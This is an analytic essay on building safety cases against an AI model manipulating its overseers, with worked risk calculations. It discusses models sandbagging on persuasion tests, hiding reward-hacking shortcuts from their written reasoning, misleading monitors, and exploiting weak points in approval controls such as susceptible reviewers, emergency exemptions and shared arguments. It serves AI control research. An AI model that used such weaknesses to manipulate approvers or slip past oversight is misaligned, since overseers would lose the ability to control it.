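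Persuasion tests with human stand-ins avoid the inconsistent simulated responses that can give a test away, but asking a model to manipulate someone may be enough to make it suspicious. A developer could instead ask the model to argue for the same policy in every conversation, but describe half of the conversations as a measure of dangerous ability. *Propensities Please* used a similar approach with harmless questions that the model could already answer. If the model persuaded less well in that half, it may have withheld effort, though detecting a gap of 2 points would again take about 4,200 conversations. Equal results would be less informative, because the model might be trying in both cases or holding back in both.

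### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so testers can search that reasoning for a plan to withhold effort. Finding such a plan would be strong evidence that the model held back, but not finding one is weak evidence that it tried, because training can stop a model from mentioning something without stopping it from doing it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened. Google meant to penalise shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

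*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of Google's findings. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so anyone reading only its reasoning would have thought a growing problem was shrinking. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

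Models can also leave things out of their reasoning even when nobody has penalised it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues rewarded a model for following hints towards wrong answers, and 88% of its responses then exploited the hints without detection. The figure was 6% when the researchers had first taught the model to admit if hints had influenced it. A developer could try similar training on an attacker before testing it, but would have to show that the attacker had also learned to admit withholding effort.

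Some evidence is more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most tested models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded only 0.3% of the time in long stretches of reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argues that this lack of control makes reasoning more useful for monitoring.

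It may be harder to confirm that newer models did their best. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. That drop in performance would not stop a model from deliberately scoring low.

A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked another's actions for violations. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on a persuasive model's own account of how hard it tried.

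### A second red team from another developer

An unrelated model has no obvious reason to protect the one under evaluation. If it persuades stand-ins whom the evaluated model failed to persuade, the first result was too low to use as a bound. This check requires a second set of conversations, and the red team has to get another company's model to cooperate. That is easier with an open model, which the red team can retrain.

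If both models fail, that's reassuring only if the second is as skilled as the first and wouldn't fail for the same reasons. Most leading models have had safety training and can often recognise tests, so their failures aren't fully independent.

### Skill or reliability

A smaller model that developers trust because it seems too weak to plan a deception is more likely to do its best as the red team, but it may not be skilled enough. Developers could use the evaluated model instead, which has the right skill, but they can't be sure that it tried its best.

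| Attacker | Skill | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Below leading models in text conversations | High, if well paid for results |
| Trusted weaker model, trained to persuade | Probably below the evaluated model | High |
| Strong model from another developer | Possibly similar, but needs checking | Uncertain |
| Evaluated model without refusals | The right level, if the changes preserve it | Low |
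| Evaluated model, also trained on the task | At least as high, if the training works | Better, but unproven for persuasion |

Persuasion is a promising skill for the trusted model, since small models can gain a lot from help in choosing their replies. But the developer can't measure how far the trusted model still falls short of the evaluated model without relying on the evaluated model to do its best. If the developer could prove that the evaluated model always did its best when asked, the developer would already have much of the evidence needed to argue that the model is trustworthy.

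A success is informative whichever attacker achieves it, because a model can hide its skill but can't show skill it doesn't have. The developer should run several attackers and start from the highest success rate any of them achieves, allowing for chance. If the evaluated model fails as an attacker, that shouldn't lower the figure, even if the model seemed to be trying.

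## Adding conservative assumptions

Even the best attacker in a developer's tests may be worse at manipulation than the model, and nobody can measure the gap unless the model cooperates. The developer can instead make a conservative assumption about the model's skill, one that overstates the danger, and check whether the safety claim still holds. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't know which lorries will cross a bridge can design it for a queue of the heaviest ones the law allows.

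Nuclear security works this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies an attacker that certain nuclear sites must be able to defend against. In the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), this attacker is a well-trained force whose members are willing to kill or die, have help from an insider, and can attack in several groups. The site's operator must show that its defences would hold, but doesn't have to estimate how likely such an attack is.

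Someone still has to decide how strong the assumed attacker should be. Several members of the public objected that the rule did not require operators to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that one government report had counted four separate hijackings that day, although the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The NRC keeps its chosen number secret. Officials disagreed about how to count the attackers even in this well-documented case, and developers will find it harder still to agree on how persuasive to assume a model is.

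For manipulation, a developer can choose among four assumptions, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption | Evidence it makes unnecessary | Safeguard it requires | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is better than the red team by a stated margin | Proof that the red team is as good as the model | Ordinary approvals that would still be safe enough with the margin added | Low |
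| The model chooses the best moment and the most susceptible person | Estimates of how often it would find them | Random choice of reviewer, waiting periods, rotation | Some delay |
| The model can persuade any one overseer of anything | Tests of how well individuals resist | Limits on what one person can authorise | A second qualified person for each protected decision |
| The model can persuade everyone who talks to it | All tests of persuasion | Reviewers who never talk to it | High, because reviewers work without its help |

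### A margin over the red team

Suppose the red team fails in every trial, and there are enough trials to put a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on its success rate. The developer could assume that the model succeeds ten times as often and use 1% in the safety case. The developer has to multiply the upper limit because multiplying the observed rate, which is zero, would add no margin.

The factor of ten needs a justification. In the experiments with professional canvassers, AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as the canvassers did and raised about three times as much in donations. But an advantage in shifting average opinion can produce a larger advantage in causing rare acts. For example, suppose overseers approve a request only if their willingness is above 80 out of 100, and their willingness is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15. A red team that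 raises everyone's willingness by 7 points would get about 2 approvals from 10,000 people. A model that raises it by 13 points would get about 9, more than four times as many.

The developer can also build a margin into the test by giving the red team advantages that the model won't have. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red team can revise its attacks more easily than the model can, and can use AI to help plan them. They doubt that this will be enough against systems that outperform humans, because such a system might find a plan the red team never considered. A margin that allows for a model using the red team's strategies more skillfully may not cover one that uses a different strategy.

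This assumption sacrifices little useful work because staff can keep using the model as before. The main drawback is that the developer has to run more trials, since the measured rate must be low enough to leave room for the margin.

### The best moment and the most susceptible person

An insider is someone with authorised access to a site or its information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its guide to insider threats that insiders can choose the most vulnerable target and the best time to act, and that they may hold positions at any level. A model that works with a company's staff every day may similarly be able to choose whom to manipulate and when.

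A developer that assumes the model always chooses well has to replace average results with the worst ones. For Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, that means using the refusal rate of about 5% after 50 or more requests instead of the overall 13.6%.

The model's success rate against the most easily persuaded reviewer is too hard to measure, so it may be easier to stop the model from choosing its reviewer. If 1 reviewer in 200 is persuaded half the time and the others never are, having a computer pick reviewers at random cuts the model's success rate from 50% to 0.25%.

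That protection disappears if the model can keep trying. Over 200 random draws, it would have a 63% chance of reaching the susceptible reviewer at least once. The company therefore has to record each refusal and treat a reworded request as the same request.

Waiting periods and daily limits can similarly keep the model from choosing when a reviewer decides. A reviewer who receives a request late on Friday could decide on Monday, and nobody would have to judge a fiftieth request in one sitting. Rotation limits how long the model can try to influence any one reviewer. The IAEA recommends it for pairs of people who watch each other handle nuclear material, because long friendship can make them complacent. An overseer's trust in a model may also grow over months of shared work. But a new reviewer knows less about the project and may miss a technical flaw that her predecessor would have seen.

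Delay is the main drawback, because an engineer can't wait until Monday to repair a service that has just failed. But if emergencies were exempt, the model could make its request during one. The IAEA advises sites to write their emergency procedures assuming that a participant could be an adversary. A company could apply this by letting engineers immediately restore an earlier version of the software, but not grant new access.

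### When any one overseer could give way

A developer can go further and assume that the model could get any one overseer to do anything, whether by argument, deception, bribery or threats. The developer then has to show that no single person can carry out the harmful act, and no longer needs to test how well individuals resist, compare the red team with the model, or check whether an AI attacker did its best. Limits on what one person can do are much easier to test, because engineers can try thousands of forbidden actions on a permission system without recruiting volunteers.

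People who guard nuclear material have good reason to plan for a compromised colleague. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, insiders carried out or helped with nearly all nuclear thefts and sabotage whose circumstances are known. In 2014, an insider at the Doel 4 nuclear plant in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months.

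The usual defence is to divide access, duties and information so that one person is unlikely to have enough to do serious harm. For the most dangerous tasks, organisations use a two-person rule. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, gives the example of American missile silos, where launching requires turning two keys at nearly the same time. The keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, so even if a model completely persuaded one officer, that officer could not launch alone.

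The second person has to understand what the first is doing. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires both people to have technical knowledge and to be in a position to detect incorrect or unauthorised work. By that standard, a manager who approves a software change after reading only its title doesn't count as a second person.

The rule must also not be open to suspension by one person. If a single administrator can waive the second approval, the model only has to persuade her. The IAEA recommends considering protection for equipment that guards a target, such as surveillance systems, as well as for the target itself. For an AI company, this means changing the approval rules should require at least as many people as approving the decisions those rules protect.

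The main drawback is the need for a second qualified person, who may be hard to find on a small team. A rule designed for human insiders also may not work as well against a persuasive model. A thief who needs an accomplice has to find someone willing to commit a crime and may be reported for asking, whereas a model with a plausible technical case can present it to a second honest person as easily as to the first.

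### How much a second approval adds

If two approvers each wrongly agree 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly agree in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the second approver therefore appears to cut the rate of wrongful approvals by a factor of 100.

Engineers distrust this calculation because one cause can make several safeguards fail together, which they call a common-cause failure. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with an independent brake on each wheel. The driver can still stop if one cable snaps, but not if something disables all the brakes at once.

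The NRC's handbook on assessing risk describes a simple way to allow for this, called the beta factor model. Let q be the chance that one approver gives way, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both give way is then:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925, which is more than ten times the risk with independent approvers.

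| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both of two approvers give way | Chance that all of three approvers give way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Once a tenth of failures share a cause, adding a third approver barely lowers the risk. Halving that share to 5% would help much more, lowering the risk with two approvers to about 1 in 1,700.

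If the model puts the same argument to both approvers, that argument can cause both to fail. Each approver's 1% failure rate is an average over strong and weak arguments. In the extreme case, 99 arguments out of 100 persuade nobody and the other one persuades everybody. Each approver then gives way 1% of the time, but they always give way together, so the second approval adds no protection.

In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, the password email fooled 1.8% of recipients and the one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. If a company sent these two emails equally often, the average employee would click 16.3% of the time. Two employees would both click on the same email 4.8% of the time, even if they never spoke to each other. This is higher than the 2.7% obtained by squaring the average, because most of the double failures come from the vacation email. An attacker who knew which email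 worked better would send only that one and fool both employees 9.5% of the time.

Two approvers can share other weaknesses. Both may rely on the model's summary of a change or ask the same model to check it, and the second may relax because the first has already agreed. Choosing people from different departments doesn't remove these weaknesses. In 1998, the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had a common-cause failure in two types of backup water pump, one driven by a motor and the other by a turbine. The different drives didn't help because the failure was in the packing, which both types had.

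Approvers should decide separately and use different evidence so that their mistakes are more independent. One could read the code while the other runs tests, and neither would see the other's decision or the model's case for the change. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could train AI monitors on different data and then check them for shared mistakes.

A developer is unlikely to know what share of its overseers' failures have a common cause. The NRC has the same problem with failures that affect more than one reactor at a site. In its preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures, only about 10% involved similar equipment in different reactors. Until the NRC has better data, its analysts assume that the link between reactors is a tenth as strong as the link between similar machines within one reactor. It also recommends repeating the calculation with other values.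 A developer could do the same and rely on two approvals only if the safety claim holds for every plausible share.

The developer could test pairs of approvers instead of guessing, but showing with 95% confidence that both give way in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without a double failure. It would also be relying on its red team's skill again, which it had hoped to avoid.

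### When everyone who talks to the model could give way

The strongest assumption is that the model can persuade everyone who communicates with it. The developer then doesn't need to test persuasion, because it has already assumed the worst result. Important decisions have to go to reviewers who never talk to the model and who rely on evidence it can't alter, such as access logs and independent test results.

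The model could still influence these reviewers through colleagues who believe its arguments and repeat them. To prevent this, reviewers could receive each request on a short form that lists what would change, who asked for it and which tests it passed, with no space for argument. If the reviewers have to read code that the model wrote, someone should first remove the comments, since these could contain a message.

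The experiment with coached debaters suggests that short, factual output makes persuasion harder, but a short statement can still be false. Similarly, Dassanayake and colleagues argue that having a second system reword the model's messages can remove persuasive language but probably not deception, because a false claim keeps its meaning in different words. They suggest having another system ask the model to support its claims. If we assume the model can persuade anyone, even a good answer isn't enough, and reviewers have to check each item on the form themselves.

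For a few harms, a physical limit could replace the reviewers. If the network connection is too slow to carry the model's weights out of the building within a year, no approval can release them that way. The developer then has to show that nobody can upgrade the connection without other people noticing and stopping them.

Finding reviewers may become difficult if nearly everyone at the company uses the model. Reviewers would have to do without its help at work and, if the company also sells it to the public, avoid it at home. Rotating staff through the role would be a problem, because an engineer who joined after six months of using the model might already believe what she had read in its answers. The company would probably need a small permanent group instead, and its members might become complacent with one another.

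### Whether the model would still be worth using

The main objection to the strongest assumptions is that they rule out the uses that make the model valuable. A researcher wants the model to explain a surprising result, and a manager asking for advice wants it to be able to change her mind. Neither can get much from a form with no space for argument. Clymer and colleagues also expect the most capable systems to do work that humans can't easily evaluate, so reviewers without AI help might be unable to judge it.

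Applying the strictest safeguards to everything would also be expensive. The company with 1,000 staff and 2.5 million exchanges a year would need about 120 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each exchange.

But few decisions need this much protection. The IAEA recommends a graded approach to nuclear security, based on the threat, how attractive the material is to a thief, and how much harm could follow. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower maximum probability for more severe harms, as aviation authorities do. If only 50 decisions a year could release the model's weights, two reviewers could each spend four hours on every decision, for a total of 400 hours, less than a quarter of one person's working year. Everyone else could keep discussing their work with the model, because believing a bad argument would not by itself let them release the weights.

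A safety case can therefore use different assumptions for different decisions. Assuming that the model is more persuasive than the red team by some margin may be enough for access to a test database, while a change to the company's main software might need two approvers. The strictest safeguards would apply only to irreversible acts such as releasing the weights.

This reply depends on sorting decisions correctly, which is hard because small permissions can add up. The IAEA warns that a thief could take small amounts of less dangerous nuclear material until the total calls for stricter protection. Similarly, twenty minor grants of access might together give the model enough to cause serious harm. The company has to grade the model's total access as well as each new request, and cancel permissions the model no longer needs.

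Some harms also don't depend on any single decision. A model might gradually persuade researchers to neglect a promising line of safety work without any reviewer receiving a request to approve. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest collecting anonymous feedback across the company and interviewing staff to detect such shifts. Feedback and interviews could reveal a change, but they can't show that the model caused it or guarantee that anyone will notice in time.

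The NRC faced a comparable limit when campaigners asked it to make nuclear plants withstand an attack by a large airliner. It decided that active defence against aircraft required military weapons and was more than it could reasonably expect of private guards. It left air attack out of the threat that operators must defeat, but told them to take measures to limit the damage from a strike. A developer could likewise exclude gradual influence from its safety claim and try to limit the damage. But the NRC could leave air defence to the armed forces and airport security, whereas a developer may have nobody else to protect its staff from its own model. A developer that excludes gradual influence should say so in the safety claim, where a regulator will see it.

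## Calculating a bound from the evidence

Suppose an AI company wants to claim that its AI system has less than a 1% chance of manipulating staff into a harmful approval over the next year. About 200 requests a year are serious enough to matter, such as requests to widen the system's access to its own weights, and two people must approve each one. A human red team has tried to talk 3,000 different stand-ins for staff into approving a harmful request, once each, and has failed every time.

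The company and its numbers are invented. Its calculation needs eight inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a success | 3,000 | Measured |
| Approvers per request | 2 | Measured, by testing the approval software |
| Serious requests a year | 200 | Measured, from last year's records |
| Stand-ins compared with real overseers | At least as easy to manipulate | Assumed |
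| Red-team shortfall | 0.5 standard deviations | Assumed |
| Spread of resistance among people | Normal distribution | Assumed |
| Share of failures with a common cause | 10% | Assumed |
| How often the system attempts manipulation | At every serious request | Assumed, to be cautious |

By the 3/n rule, the trials put a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the red team's success rate. The 95% accounts only for chance variation in those trials, so every later calculation also depends on the assumptions.

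### Resistance thresholds

To infer the system's success rate from the red team's, the company needs a model of how people differ. Suppose each person has a resistance threshold, the amount of persuasive pressure needed to make her approve the harmful request. An attacker succeeds with everyone whose threshold is below the pressure it can apply.

If thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a red team that succeeds with 0.1% of people reaches those more than 3.09 standard deviations below the average. A system that can apply half a standard deviation more pressure reaches everyone more than 2.59 below it, or 0.48% of people. In symbols, if p is the red team's success rate and d is the shortfall in standard deviations:

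system's success rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share back into x.

Geneticists use the same model for diseases that appear when a person's combined genetic and environmental risk crosses a threshold. *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction* (Dahlqwist, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) calculates that halving a disease's prevalence from 5% to 2.5% takes a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, and finds that the same shift prevents a larger proportion of cases when the disease is rarer. By the paper's formula, a shift of 0.32 would cut a prevalence of 0.1% by about two thirds.

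For a red team the shift runs the other way, so a given shortfall multiplies rare successes more than common ones:

| Red team's success rate | Shortfall of 0.2 | Shortfall of 0.5 | Shortfall of 1.0 | Multiplier at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 39% | 4 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.48% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.022% | 0.064% | 0.33% | 33 |

This is because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its edge. Out of 100,000 people, a red team with a 0.1% success rate can persuade 100, and the next standard deviation contains about 1,730 more, or 17 for each person the red team could persuade. A red team with a 10% success rate can persuade 10,000, and the next standard deviation contains fewer than three more for each of those.

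Running more trials therefore lowers the system's limit by a smaller factor than the red team's. Ten times as many clean trials would lower the red team's limit from 0.1% to 0.01%, but with a shortfall of 1.0, the system's limit would fall only from 1.8% to 0.33%.

### From one approver to a year

With a shortfall of 0.5, each approver gives way at most 0.48% of the time. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the formula for shared failures puts the chance that both give way at:

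0.1 × 0.0048 + (0.9 × 0.0048)² ≈ 0.0005

That is about 1 in 2,000 per request. Over 200 requests, the chance of at least one harmful approval is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| Shortfall | One approver gives way | Both give way | Annual risk, 200 requests | Annual risk, 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.010% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.19% | 0.020% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.48% | 0.050% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
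| 1.0 | 1.8% | 0.21% | 34% | 4.1% |

With 200 requests a year, the company can't support its 1% claim even if the red team is as good as the system. If it cuts the number to 20, it can support the claim as long as the shortfall is no more than about 0.5. The cut has to remove the other 180 opportunities for harm, so putting ten requests on one form wouldn't reduce the risk.

The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly multiplies a failure rate by the number of uses, and repeats the calculation for strict, medium and broad definitions of failure. If the company counted every request on which at least one approver gave way, its annual limit would be 84% instead of 9.5%.

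### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the 9.5% result and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Better case | Annual risk | Worse case | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious requests a year | 20 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 63% |
| Share of failures with a common cause | 1% | 1.4% | 50% | 38% |
| Red-team shortfall | None | 2.0% | 1.0 | 34% |
| Trials without a success | 10,000 | 3.4% | 1,000 | 24% |
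| Approvers per request | 3 | 9.1% | 1 | 62% |

The number of requests has the largest effect, but the company can count requests and reduce them. The shortfall and the share of common-cause failures are more worrying, because their effects are nearly as large and nobody has measured either one for people overseeing an AI system. These ranges are also guesses, and a shortfall of 1.5 would raise the annual risk to 80%.

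The company could try to make up for a shortfall by running more trials. To bring the risk back down to 2%, it would need about 18,000 clean trials for a shortfall of 0.5 and about 139,000 for a shortfall of 1.0. The trials would have to stay clean, since even one success in the original 3,000 would have raised the annual risk from 9.5% to 14%. For the shortfall of 0.5, the company could also bring the risk down to 2% by reducing the number of requests from 200 to 40.

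### Whether experiments can supply the shortfall

Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders report differences in success rates, which the threshold model can convert into standard deviations. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy ended up supporting it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The outcomes of two studies described earlier, the quiz and the week of text messages, can also be converted this way.

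| Outcome | AI | Humans | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of a policy who came to support it | 48% | 24–34% | 0.36–0.66 |
| Quiz takers who chose the wrong answer they were steered towards | 45.7% | 35.4% | 0.27 |
| Volunteers who installed an app after a week of messages | 46% | 18% | About 0.8 |

Using these gaps as the shortfall would give an annual risk of 5% to 21%. The gaps make 0.5 a reasonable starting value, but we can't tell from them whether it is high enough.

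The conversion to standard deviations is uncertain. AI's lead over the coached debaters and the canvassers was 4 to 6 points on the 100-point opinion scale. If unrelated factors give opinions a standard deviation of 20 points, that lead is 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, about half what the same experiments give when we count people who changed sides. For overseers, the lead should be compared with how much their resistance to a harmful request varies, which none of these studies measured. If overseers vary less than survey participants, the same lead equals more standard deviations.

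Complying with a harmful request is also a different kind of outcome, because it may mean breaking a rule. Hackenburg and colleagues call their £1 donation low-stakes and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake. The petition experiment suggests that a gap in opinions may not predict a gap in actions.

AI's lead also varied from person to person, but the threshold model assumes it is the same for everyone. The lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those fairly supportive, although supporters had less room to increase their support. It was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An overseer who should refuse a request is likely to be both opposed, which went with a larger lead, and knowledgeable, which went with a smaller one.

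A better estimate would come from a harmless approval task at which both the red team and the system sometimes succeed. If the red team succeeded 10% of the time and the system 15%, the gap would be about 0.25. The company would still have to show that the system had tried its best and that the gap would be no larger for a harmful request.

Toxicologists have dealt with a similar gap in their evidence by choosing a cautious number. In *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* (1975), Mantel, Bohidar and colleagues illustrated a way to calculate doses with a cancer risk of at most 1 in 100 million, which is far too low to observe in animals. They assumed that cutting the dose tenfold lowers the risk by only one standard deviation on the normal scale. At that rate, reducing the risk from 1% to 1 in 100 million means dividing the dose by about 1,900. AI developers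 could similarly agree on a standard shortfall, such as 1.0, which is larger than every gap in the table. The invented company could then allow only four serious requests a year under its 1% claim.

### The shape of the tail

The 3,000 clean trials reveal almost nothing about how many people have thresholds just beyond the red team's reach, so the company gets that number from the normal curve. Other curves with the same standard deviation fit the trials equally well:

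| Distribution of thresholds | What 0.1% becomes with a shortfall of 0.5 | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (a bell curve with longer tails) | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| Normal | 0.48% | 9.5% |
| Uniform (spread evenly between two limits) | 14.5% | Over 99% |

Longer tails lower the estimate here because they thin out more slowly, so fewer people have thresholds just above what the red team can reach. The dangerous case is a cluster of people who only just resist the red team. A perfectly uniform spread is unlikely, but staff who have taken the same training and follow the same checklist might well have similar thresholds.

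Toxicologists have argued over the same problem. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, criticised a proposal to describe how sensitive people are to poisons with a log-normal curve (a normal curve for the logarithm of the dose). Another curve closely matched the log-normal over most of the observable range, but gave a risk of 1 in 100 at a dose where the log-normal gave 1 in 100,000. They also fitted three types of curve to 198 datasets on human variability, and the log-normal fitted best in only 38.

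The sum of many small, independent influences tends to follow a normal curve, which is the usual reason for assuming one. Crump and colleagues reply that this approximation is worst in the tails. In one of their examples, ten factors combined to produce a true risk of 1 in 100,000, but the estimate from the log-normal curve was 1 in 100 million.

Research on language models has found a similar weakness. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of at most 1,000 prompts to try to predict the worst result among tens of thousands. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer. Fitting a normal curve to scores based on all these probabilities underestimated the worst case 72% of the time. Fitting a line to only the ten highest scores and extending it reduced this to 34%.

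The company could borrow this idea by asking stand-ins how close they came to approving and extrapolating from the few who came closest. But Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. They warn that real adversaries may adapt, and a control evaluation has to assume that the system will adapt.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to measure failures under conditions that make them common, then estimate how often they would happen under normal conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth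 of a failure. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) made failures common by reversing the effect of a model's safety training. In one example, the model was supposed to write code that compares two secrets without leaking information, and 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures. Their method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled attempts, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

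These methods work because researchers can calculate how likely each version of a model is to write a given answer, which nobody can do for a person. Testers could make stand-ins easier to persuade by rushing them, but they couldn't calculate how likely the same people would have been to approve with more time. The methods could show how often a system attempts manipulation, but the company already assumes that it always does. They could also reduce the computation needed to measure rare approvals by simulated overseers, though the simulations might still not behave like people.

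When estimates disagree, a safety case should usually take the higher one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One method treated parts of a model's internal activity as independent when they might not be, and tended to overestimate rare events. It could still score better than other methods when underestimates were heavily penalised, and the paper suggests that such a method may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk. But this caution has a limit, because assuming the uniform curve would rule out almost any system. To reject it, the company needs evidence about the curve's shape, such as success rates from red teams of several strengths.

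### Attempts that affect one another

The annual figure of 9.5% assumes that the 200 requests are independent, but dropping that assumption could raise it only slightly. However the requests are linked, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is just under 10%.

More seriously, the risk per request may rise during the year as the system learns from refusals or builds trust. If its advantage over the red team grew steadily from 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations over the 200 requests, the annual risk would be about 20%. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* describes a similar mistake in biology. Standard formulas assume that each bacterium has an independent chance of causing an infection. But some bacteria help one another, so estimates for low doses based on results at high doses can be wrong.

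Correlation between trials can also raise the calculated risk a lot. If the red team had tried ten times on each of 300 stand-ins, and each person's answer was nearly always the same from one try to the next, the 3,000 trials would provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The annual risk would then be 58%.

### A strategy the red team never tried

In the threshold model, everyone falls in a single order from easiest to hardest to manipulate, and a stronger attacker gets further along it. But a different strategy could change the order. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a small fraction of ambitious staff might compromise security for extreme personal gain, while others might help a system in good faith because it had convinced them that it deserved freedom. Someone who is immune to one of these approaches could be the easiest person to manipulate with the other.

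Changing the approach can also matter more than any measured difference between AI and humans. In the hospital phishing trial, the click rates for the password and vacation emails were 1.6 standard deviations apart. A shortfall that large would give the company an annual risk of 88%. Language models can be even more sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways. In one case, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 200 billion to about 1 in 670.

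The company can allow separately for a strategy the red team missed. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has such a strategy, and that the strategy would win over both approvers 5% of the time. With 200 requests a year, the strategy would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the annual risk would be 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 19%.

With 20 requests, it would be about 7%, and the unknown strategy would account for more than 6 of those percentage points. Another 3,000 trials of the strategies the red team already knows wouldn't reduce that part. The company would do better to add a barrier that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

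## Deciding when the argument no longer holds

A calculated bound applies to one model, one set of attackers and one way of working. Any of these can change within months, so a safety case should state in advance which changes would invalidate it. If the developer waits until a change happens, the decision will fall to people who want to keep using the model and may take its advice every day.

The developer can retest, restrict what the model may do, or withdraw the claim and stop any use that only the claim had justified.

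| Sign | What a reviewer would see | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats the best red teamers | A higher success rate on a harmless version of the overseer's task | Withdraw the claim, unless its margin covers the gap |
| Results still climb with more elicitation (work to bring out an attacker's full ability) | The latest round of prompting or training made the attacker more successful | Retest with the stronger attacker |
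| The bound depends on staff resisting | The risk exceeds the limit if one overseer approves everything | Restrict what one person can authorise |
| The model's role or memory has grown | More serious requests, permissions, hours or stored notes than in the test | Restrict the model to the role in the test, then retest |
| A new model has replaced the old one | A new version, or further training of the same one | Retest before staff use it |

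### Turning the signs into limits

The invented company could keep its annual risk to about 1% with 20 serious requests a year if the system's lead over the red team was at most 0.5 standard deviations. A reviewer can check this limit using harmless requests. If the best red teamer succeeds with such a request 10% of the time, a lead of 0.5 means the system succeeds 22% of the time.

The claim should lapse as soon as the data can't rule out a lead that large. Suppose the red teamer succeeds 10% of the time and the system 15%, with 500 conversations each. The estimated lead is 0.25, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.41, so the claim stands. With only 100 conversations each, the same percentages give an upper limit of about 0.62, so the claim lapses. The company could collect more data but couldn't rely on the claim in the meantime.

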